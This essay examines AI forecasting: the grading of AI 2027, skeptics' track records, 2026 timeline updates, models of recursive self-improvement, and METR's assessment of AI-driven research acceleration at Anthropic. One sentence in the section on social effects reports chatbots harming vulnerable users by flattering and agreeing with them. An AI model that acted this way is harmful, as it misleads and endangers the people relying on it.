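Forecasts from groups are a less selective test. In a survey at the start of 2025, people slightly overestimated AI's results for that year. They predicted that the best score by December on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on repairing real software, would be 88 percent, but it was 81 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group should not change their views much because of such errors. It also explains why people who predict test scores accurately may not be as accurate about when human-level AI will arrive. People who expected it before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but someone who thinks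 the tests reveal little about progress towards human-level AI can expect both high scores and a late date.

Forecasters also do better with overall trends than with particular discoveries. In December 2026, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and joined several large technology companies in urging a rapid move to new encryption methods. The details were still unclear, but Zvi, in *AI #197*, took the news as a warning that AI will gain abilities in ways nobody had considered. Popper's argument about future knowledge gives reason to expect such surprises. A forecaster can extend a curve of test scores without knowing which discovery will produce the next point.

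### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses, even if each is unlikely. Detail also makes it possible to grade a scenario against what happens.

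*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) gives each quantity in the AI 2027 scenario a multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For example, in the scenario, companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI reached that figure by October, after about six months, so on this simple calculation valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

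To get an overall grade, the authors averaged the multipliers within each category, such as revenue or compute (the computing power that companies use), and then combined the categories. This gave between 58 and 66 percent, which they summarise as roughly 65. Taking the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, because seven of them concern compute, which mostly grew at the predicted pace. The authors prefer the lower figures because they consider compute less important than what companies can do with it. That choice is reasonable, and it makes their own scenario look worse, but the headline figure could have been 84 percent with the same facts.

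The grade also depends on which version of a forecast is used. METR's time horizon for an 80 percent success rate grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

AI 2027's forecast of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, scored very low. METR later published a randomised trial in which software developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then decided that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. They thought it had only reached their scenario's starting level by the end of that year. One of them explained in the newsletter Second Thoughts that the low score therefore comes mostly from a wrong starting point, and less from slow growth.

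The scenario's qualitative predictions did better. It predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that many companies would find uses for them anyway. The forecasters grade this as broadly accurate, and it is a good description of a moderately capable system. Although they are known for predicting superintelligence, they predicted this intermediate stage well.

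In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August and estimated 70 to 90 percent, with about 75 as Kokotajlo's working figure. The rise from 65 may not mean that progress sped up, because they changed which predictions they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly. They had expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise from 72 to 85 percent, but the best score was 74.5. They also dropped compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well.

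Kokotajlo uses the grade to forecast. He writes a detailed scenario, waits, measures how fast events are following it, and adjusts the remaining dates to match. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI that can replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. The method works only if events keep following the scenario's path and their pace relative to it stays about constant.

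### Social and political effects

Events have differed from the AI 2027 scenario mostly in how governments and the public have responded. In the scenario, China's government combines its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring compute a high priority, but by August 2026 the scenario's authors had seen no sign of this. OpenBrain, a fictional AI company in the scenario, also has security that can withstand criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and they did not think OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level. They called their forecast of public salience, a survey measure of how much AI matters to people, their biggest error, although they suspected that they had chosen a poor survey.

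Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also weak on social effects. He expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor report that his social predictions were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, and that he conceded this on a podcast with one of them. Many other experts warned that AI would soon manipulate elections on a large scale, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not happened. Few people foresaw how many would take up AI companions, or that chatbots could harm vulnerable users by flattering and agreeing with them, which is now called "AI psychosis". Vinge had expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached, but American unemployment was still low in May 2026.

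Narayanan and Kapoor explain these failures by arguing that social effects emerge from how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. That explanation fits propaganda and AI companions well, but not revenue, which also depends on what millions of people decide to do. AI 2027 predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The forecasters in the 2025 survey did worse, underestimating the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, but they correctly predicted that it would grow.

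Perhaps it is better to distinguish quantities with a steady trend, such as test scores and revenue, from events that depend on a few people's choices or on a use nobody had thought of. Export controls and a Chinese national AI project, for example, depend on particular governments. This distinction would explain why AI's abilities are usually easier to forecast than its social effects, without implying that social effects are unforeseeable in principle.

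Detailed scenarios can fail even when their writers understand the technology, because every step has to come true. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true. The chance that all ten do is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. Readers who remember the story as a whole will therefore be too confident in it, even if each step is likely.

The success of forecasts about AI's abilities is evidence against the claim that the future of AI is already unpredictable. A defender of the prediction horizon can answer that all the forecasts graded so far cover a period when humans did most AI research. If AI takes over that research, the trends that made its abilities predictable may change, and there is no earlier case to learn from.

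### How skeptics have done

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that they had held up well and that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Many of them have the form "no earlier than" a given date. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and no robot in regular use would carry a parcel from a van through the front door. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he declared both predictions correct ahead of time because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability.

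Brooks has been right about robots when many companies were wrong. But a "no earlier than" prediction stays correct even if the event comes fifty years after the date given, or never. His record shows that the enthusiasts were too early, but it is little evidence of whether he knows when such robots will come. He now thinks robots to help the elderly are much further away than 2028.

Brooks's record on language models is more debatable. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from ideas already in print. He counts large language models, which became famous in 2023 and whose key paper appeared in 2017, as that next big thing. He admits he had no idea what it would be. His dates are impressive, but large language models are themselves deep neural networks, so a stricter grader could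 say that deep learning lasted longer than he expected.

Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what companies promised. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. Waymo appears to run one already, but Brooks objects that remote staff still tell the cars what to do in difficult cases. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his objection. So many cars requested confirmation from staff at dark traffic lights that the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked intersections. From a passenger's perspective, though, the car still has no driver. Brooks is unusually open about his scoring, but an independent grader might well have counted the prediction as wrong.

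Skeptics' forecasts about AI research have held up less well than their forecasts about robots. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They gave no date, so nobody can score this claim strictly, but evidence from late 2026 makes it difficult to defend. They also doubted that AI would clearly beat trained people at political forecasting or persuasion, and they expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecast that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Both forecasts about 2027 remain open.

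### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have changed a lot, moving later during 2025 and then earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the earlier April dates mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. The table gives Kokotajlo's estimates for two milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to give up all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

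| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The August and November estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows progress down.

A simple model from the August update shows why such dates move so easily. Let $u$ be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and suppose that $u - 1$ doubles every $d$ months. The time until uplift reaches a target $u^*$ is

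$$t = d \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

where $u_0$ is uplift today. Kokotajlo's median estimates were $u_0 = 2$, $d = 5$ and $u^* = 20$. That gives $5 \times \log_2 19$, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Anthropic's staff, in an internal survey, had put their own uplift at about 4. With that figure the answer is September 2027. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the lowest value from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and it gives spring 2030. The model's answer therefore moves by two and a half years depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

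One wrong input ruined a careful forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made in 2020. She modelled when companies could afford enough computing power to train AI that would transform the world. Alexander's later review, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she was close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that better algorithms would make computing 30 percent more effective each year, and the review put the true figure at about 200 percent. Over five years, computing becomes about 3.7 times as effective at the first rate ($1.3^5$) and 243 times as effective at the second ($3^5$), so her error made powerful AI look further away than it was. She had said she was least sure of this input.

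The change in November followed a METR report on Anthropic, described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI itself. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that, judged by AI's contribution alone, real progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, a closely related measure, research uplift, had been far behind the scenario's other measures.

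Few specialists expected AI progress to accelerate as it did in 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A year earlier, progress had been slower than Greenblatt thought it might be. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for very rapid progress, perhaps to eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but the horizon's doubling time shortened only from about 185 days to about 135.

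It is unclear how far the METR report can be relied on. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, a kind of measure that the writer Ramez Naam objects to. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research work are much shorter than tests suggest. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. METR's and Naam's findings can both be true if AI is improving quickly at work that is easy to check and slowly at work that is not.

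Forecasts for the next few years differ widely even among people who take superintelligence seriously. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that view an outlier and reports that most of the AI safety community expects such extreme risks in a few years. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than there would be before then, or if it fails when nothing happens in 2027.

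## Whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway growth

Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 disagree with those who expect one much later mainly about whether each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner, and for how long that would continue. Most of them accept that AI already helps with AI research.

### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers worked out what that assumption requires in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is short:

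1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers set loose time limits of centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the other two. He also made an exception for "defeaters", such as a disaster that ends research or a decision not to build the machines.

He defended premise 1 partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For premise 2 he relied on the idea of an extendible method, meaning one that people can refine to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to produce something far smarter. Programmers can usually improve a program, so if they reach human level by programming, they can probably go past it.

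The explosion comes from premise 3. Chalmers supported this premise with the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the generation that designed it. After 50 generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. But this calculation leaves out time. If each generation took twice as long to design as the one before, growth would be too slow to call an explosion.

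Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was that small differences between people can lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer although his abilities were not enormously greater than an average person's. This is weak evidence because Turing worked when the field was new, so his success does not show that a small advantage still produces large results once the easy discoveries have been made.

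Chalmers's argument also starts the feedback loop later than it needs to, with machines that outdo the best humans. A moderately capable system that saves researchers time already helps to build its successor. The loop may therefore have started even if AI cannot yet do research from end to end, though this limitation suggests that the loop is weaker than it would be if AI did all the research.

### Thorstad's objections

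The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an explosion relies on scientifically implausible growth assumptions. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling chip density at the same rate as in the early 1970s now takes more than 18 times as many researchers. Naam made a similar point years ago in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, noting that progress in drug development seems to be slowing exponentially.

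Defenders of the runaway growth argument can accept this evidence, because an AI company gets additional research labor from its own product, while chip companies had to hire and train those extra researchers. If AI provides 18 times as much research labor by the time the work is 18 times as hard, progress continues at the same speed. The evidence therefore shows how much added difficulty the feedback has to overcome, but not that it will fail to do so.

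Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This objection depends on the scale used to measure performance. Each 400 points added to a player's Elo lead multiplies the ratio of their expected score to their opponent's by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in that ratio. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence. This is also a problem for Chalmers, because "10 percent more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a unit.

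Another objection is that growth must eventually run into physical limits, such as the supply of energy and chips. That is true of every process, but an explosion could still produce superintelligence before it stops if the limit is far enough above human ability. Thorstad's most serious objection, which is easier to assess with a model, is that research has bottlenecks, meaning inputs that better AI does not speed up.

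### A simple model of the loop

Let $A$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. Suppose it grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{a-b}$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $a$ measures how much improving the software adds to research by automating more of it, and $b$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time $A$ doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by $2^{a-b}$, so each doubling takes $2^{b-a}$ times as long as the last.

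Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If $a-b = 0.2$, the ratio is $2^{-0.2}$, or about 0.87, so the second doubling takes about three and a half months and the third about three. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$4 + 4(0.87) + 4(0.87)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.87} \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

If $a-b = -0.2$, the ratio is about 1.15. Each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and $A$ never becomes infinite. Ten doublings multiply $A$ by 1,024, so the cases compare like this:

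| $a-b$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 23 months | 6 months |
| 0 | 1 | 40 months | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 81 months | 27 years |

Growth is exponential when $a-b = 0$. It reaches infinity at a finite date only if $a-b$ is positive, but even a tiny positive value is enough. Small positive and negative values still produce similar growth in the early years. The first ten doublings take about 38 months when $a-b = 0.02$ and about 43 months when it is $-0.02$, so only very good data from those years could distinguish the two cases.

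As with the equation for a true singularity, the infinity only shows where the model stops applying. No software can be infinitely efficient. For example, a program that sorts a list has to read the list. Naam objected to the word "singularity" for this reason, saying, "The graph wouldn't suddenly go to infinity." Dvorsky replied that nobody claims it would, and that the worry is about reaching a very high value quickly. The model supports Dvorsky, because in the first case $A$ has grown a millionfold by the 29th month, though the equation may have failed before then or may still be roughly right.

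A two-year build-up is also slower than what some authors have meant by an explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one taking minutes, hours or days, and a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to reach superintelligence within weeks of a critical point. With $a-b = 0.2$, doublings become that short only towards the end.

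### What could break the loop

In the model, better software is the only input to research that matters. In practice, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes ten days, five spent on thinking and coding and five on waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days, or 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. With a fixed supply of computing power, $a$ would therefore shrink as AI improved, and $a-b$ could fall below zero even if it started above it.

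How strict this limit is depends on whether researchers can substitute thought for experiments. A common compromise in economics is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

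With compute fixed, ten times as much labor makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 12.6 times as fast. The returns diminish, but the speedup has no ceiling, unlike in the example of the ten-day project. A crux of the dispute is which description is more accurate when labor increases a hundredfold, and nobody has yet run a laboratory under those conditions.

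Luuk simulated a stricter version of the bottleneck, in which an agent searches for improvements by testing hypotheses. Intelligence affects only which hypotheses the agent tests, not how long each test takes. If $s$ is the chance that the agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and $r$ is the share of hypotheses that would work, each test succeeds with probability $s + (1-s)r$. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis ($s = 1$) can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time ($s = 0.1$). When tests took 100 times as long, as Luuk assumed for physical experiments, even the agent with $s = 1$ took 902 units of time instead of about 9.

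The ceiling follows from Luuk's assumptions, so the simulations illustrate his argument but don't test whether it holds in the real world. A real researcher can also invent a quicker test or run many tests at once. Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where trial and error can be much faster. AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run still takes weeks and is expensive. His bottleneck therefore applies better to an AI inventing new drugs or machines than to one improving its own software.

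### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until 2026, both sides had to rely on evidence from other industries. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far about the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. It estimates that AI R&D at Anthropic was twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared the index's growth before and after October 2025. According to the report, as quoted by Zvi, scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

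That result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The result also depends on whether the data include models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

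METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It made a very uncertain guess that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The report therefore does not attribute all of the change since October 2025 to the loop.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks its estimate could be too high or too low. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate may understate future progress if automating more research tasks speeds it up further. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in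 this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

The public has to take the 80 percent figure largely on METR's word, because Anthropic's redactions let outsiders check only part of the evidence. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, figures for training compute and agent spending, and internal analyses, and it conducted about 15 interviews. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable if the loop is strong.

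### What Anthropic concluded about itself

Anthropic reached a more cautious conclusion in its August 2026 Risk Report, which said that AI had significantly sped up research but had not doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had also become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvements.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. So Anthropic and METR disagreed less about the numbers than about how to describe them.

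Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company matches safety measures to its models' abilities. It sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI research done by AI plausibly explains the change. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

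METR had been more critical of an earlier version of Anthropic's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about these risks. METR particularly criticized a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions.

### How much faster the researchers are

Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI increases their output have risen quickly. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, according to The Decoder. By October, informal polls gave an average of about 12 for the best internal model. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

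Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the ambiguous claim that AI makes employees four times more productive. Under its definition, the company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have employees who could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay expresses doubt that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

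Estimates based on lines of code are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In July, METR (2026) tried to convert this number into a speedup for researchers. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a simple Cobb-Douglas model gives a speedup of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. These figures still assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI helps only with coding.

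Experiments on public projects, which used older AI, show even smaller gains. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI made developers take 19 percent longer. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The estimated reduction for new recruits was only 4 percent. METR warned that the true gains could be much higher, because the experiment may have lost the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

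None of these measurements establishes how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, where people use better models and spend far more on running them. But they show why METR gave more weight to what the company's models could do than to how productive its employees felt.

### From faster progress to an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the overall pace of AI progress to estimate how much faster algorithms are improving. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress and training compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must become three times as fast for the overall pace to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

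She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, and so grows with the square root of labor. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast therefore requires labor to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is a factor of about ten.

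Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement adds little support for either figure, though, because METR thinks the polls are very weak evidence and she says the right figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Tadepalli challenges the assumption about compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR excluded an acceleration in the growth of training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if labor and research compute both triple relative to their old trend, software progress triples too, without labor having to become seven times as productive. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

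Anthropic's figures for research compute are private, so his argument rests partly on what a sensible company would do. The distinction between gains that come directly from AI and gains from extra chips matters for whether growth can run away, even if one counts AI as the ultimate cause because it was the reason for buying the chips. Software can copy itself in seconds, but a loop that needs ten times as much hardware at each stage would be limited by how fast factories could make the chips and how fast investors would fund them.

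Cotra's subtitle is that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The simple model shows where a claim like this can come from. When $a-b$ is positive, the time remaining before the infinity is

$$T - t = \frac{1}{(a-b)g}$$

where $g$ is the current growth rate. If $g$ doubles, the remaining time halves. So if the pace has doubled over the past year, the remaining time has gone from two years to one, whatever the exact value of $a-b$.

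The weak point is the assumption that $a-b$ is positive. METR's main number compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it cannot show whether the rate is still increasing.

Growth can even double permanently without an explosion. Suppose staff and compute keep growing at a steady rate $g_X$, and that their combined effect on research has an exponent $c$. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, the growth of $A$ settles at

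$$g_A = \frac{c\,g_X}{b-a}$$

If $b = 0.8$ and AI contributes nothing to research, then $a = 0$ and $b-a = 0.8$. If AI improves until $a = 0.4$, then $b-a$ is halved and growth settles at twice its old rate, but the feedback is still too weak to cause runaway growth. METR's findings fit this case as well as they fit the early part of an explosion. We could tell the two apart by whether the pace of progress keeps rising once staff and compute stop growing faster.

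### The arguments from outside the companies

Naam argued in September that an explosion is not imminent, according to Noahpinion, the newsletter of the economist Noah Smith. Naam pointed to the short length of the research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI. He also argued that each improvement in AI should add less speed than the last, and that faster progress would need exponentially more money and compute. Finally, he saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's report has weakened that last point, at least for tasks that are easy to check. His point about short tasks fits METR's account better. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this would change soon.

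According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that $b$ is greater than zero, which makes an explosion less likely but still possible, since $a$ could be larger than $b$. Past spending is also an uncertain guide to $a$, because until recently companies were paying mostly for human researchers.

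Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing AI research with mathematics. He writes that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI improves this quickly wherever people can check answers and give a model thousands of rounds of practice. He believes AI research meets both conditions and benefits from the persistence and broad knowledge that current systems already have. He also expects each automated researcher to do far more work in a week than a person can.

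The comparison works well for some parts of AI research. A model can try to make a piece of code run faster and find out within minutes whether it worked. The comparison works less well for choosing which idea deserves a large training run. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but the only way to be sure that an idea works at full scale may be to do the full-scale run, because ideas that look good in small experiments sometimes fail in large ones. If Patel is right, the parts of research that are quick to check should become automatic first, while expensive experiments make up a growing share of the time and cost. This is the same bottleneck as in the ten-day project, and Anthropic's redacted data might show whether it is severe.

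### What an explosion would mean for prediction

Near the threshold, small errors in $a-b$ produce large errors in the predicted date of an explosion. With a first doubling of four months, the model reaches infinity after about 60 months if $a-b$ is 0.1, after 31 months if it is 0.2, and after about 17 months if it is 0.4. If $a-b$ is slightly below zero, no explosion happens. Nobody has measured $a$ or $b$ that precisely. An explosion is therefore hard to foresee because present-day research is poorly measured, not because greater minds are incomprehensible. Better data could make it easier to foresee, and companies already hold some of that data.

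Once an explosion was under way, forecasts based on the current pace of software progress would be wrong within months, and governments would have little time to react to surprises. Dvorsky's "social event horizon", a blind spot about what smarter machines would do to society, is more plausible in an explosion than if progress were slow. But an explosion in software would not by itself shorten drug trials or the construction of power stations, so a forecaster could still expect the physical economy to change later than software, unless AI systems found ways around those delays.

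The growth model also has no variable for the systems' goals or for who would control the systems, so two explosions with the same $a$ and $b$ could lead to very different worlds.

Slower growth would not make the future easy to predict either. Even with $a-b = -0.2$, software becomes a thousand times more capable for a given amount of computing power in less than seven years. Noah Smith doubts that the question of an explosion matters as much as people think, pointing out that steady progress would soon make AI superhuman in most fields anyway.

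## The case that AI is an ordinary technology with slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people overstate the importance of an intelligence explosion, but for a different reason from Smith's. They argue that AI changes society only when people put it to use, which will take decades however fast research advances. They made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and have since defended it in a newsletter of the same name.

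### What the thesis claims

Narayanan and Kapoor present the claim that AI is normal technology as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool under human control, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help explain its effects on society. They predict that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They prescribe treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, without drastic measures against superintelligence.

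A reader can accept one of these claims and reject another, for example by agreeing that today's AI is a tool but expecting that to change within five years. The authors also think human choices could still lead to very different futures, even one like AI 2027. If governments ignored their advice and AI then transformed the world in five years, the prediction would have failed, but the advice might still have been good.

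A September 2025 guide for readers of AI as Normal Technology reduces the thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes lies between an improvement in AI's abilities and an effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The authors call this a very weak claim, which many readers find almost tautological. It is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether the chain takes four years or forty. The prediction that the effects will take decades therefore needs separate evidence, which the authors find in what they call speed limits.

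### How a hospital tool reaches patients

Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and its own limits:

| Stage | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the work of making a product fit its use |
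| Early adoption | Surveys | Time to learn, and concern about safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

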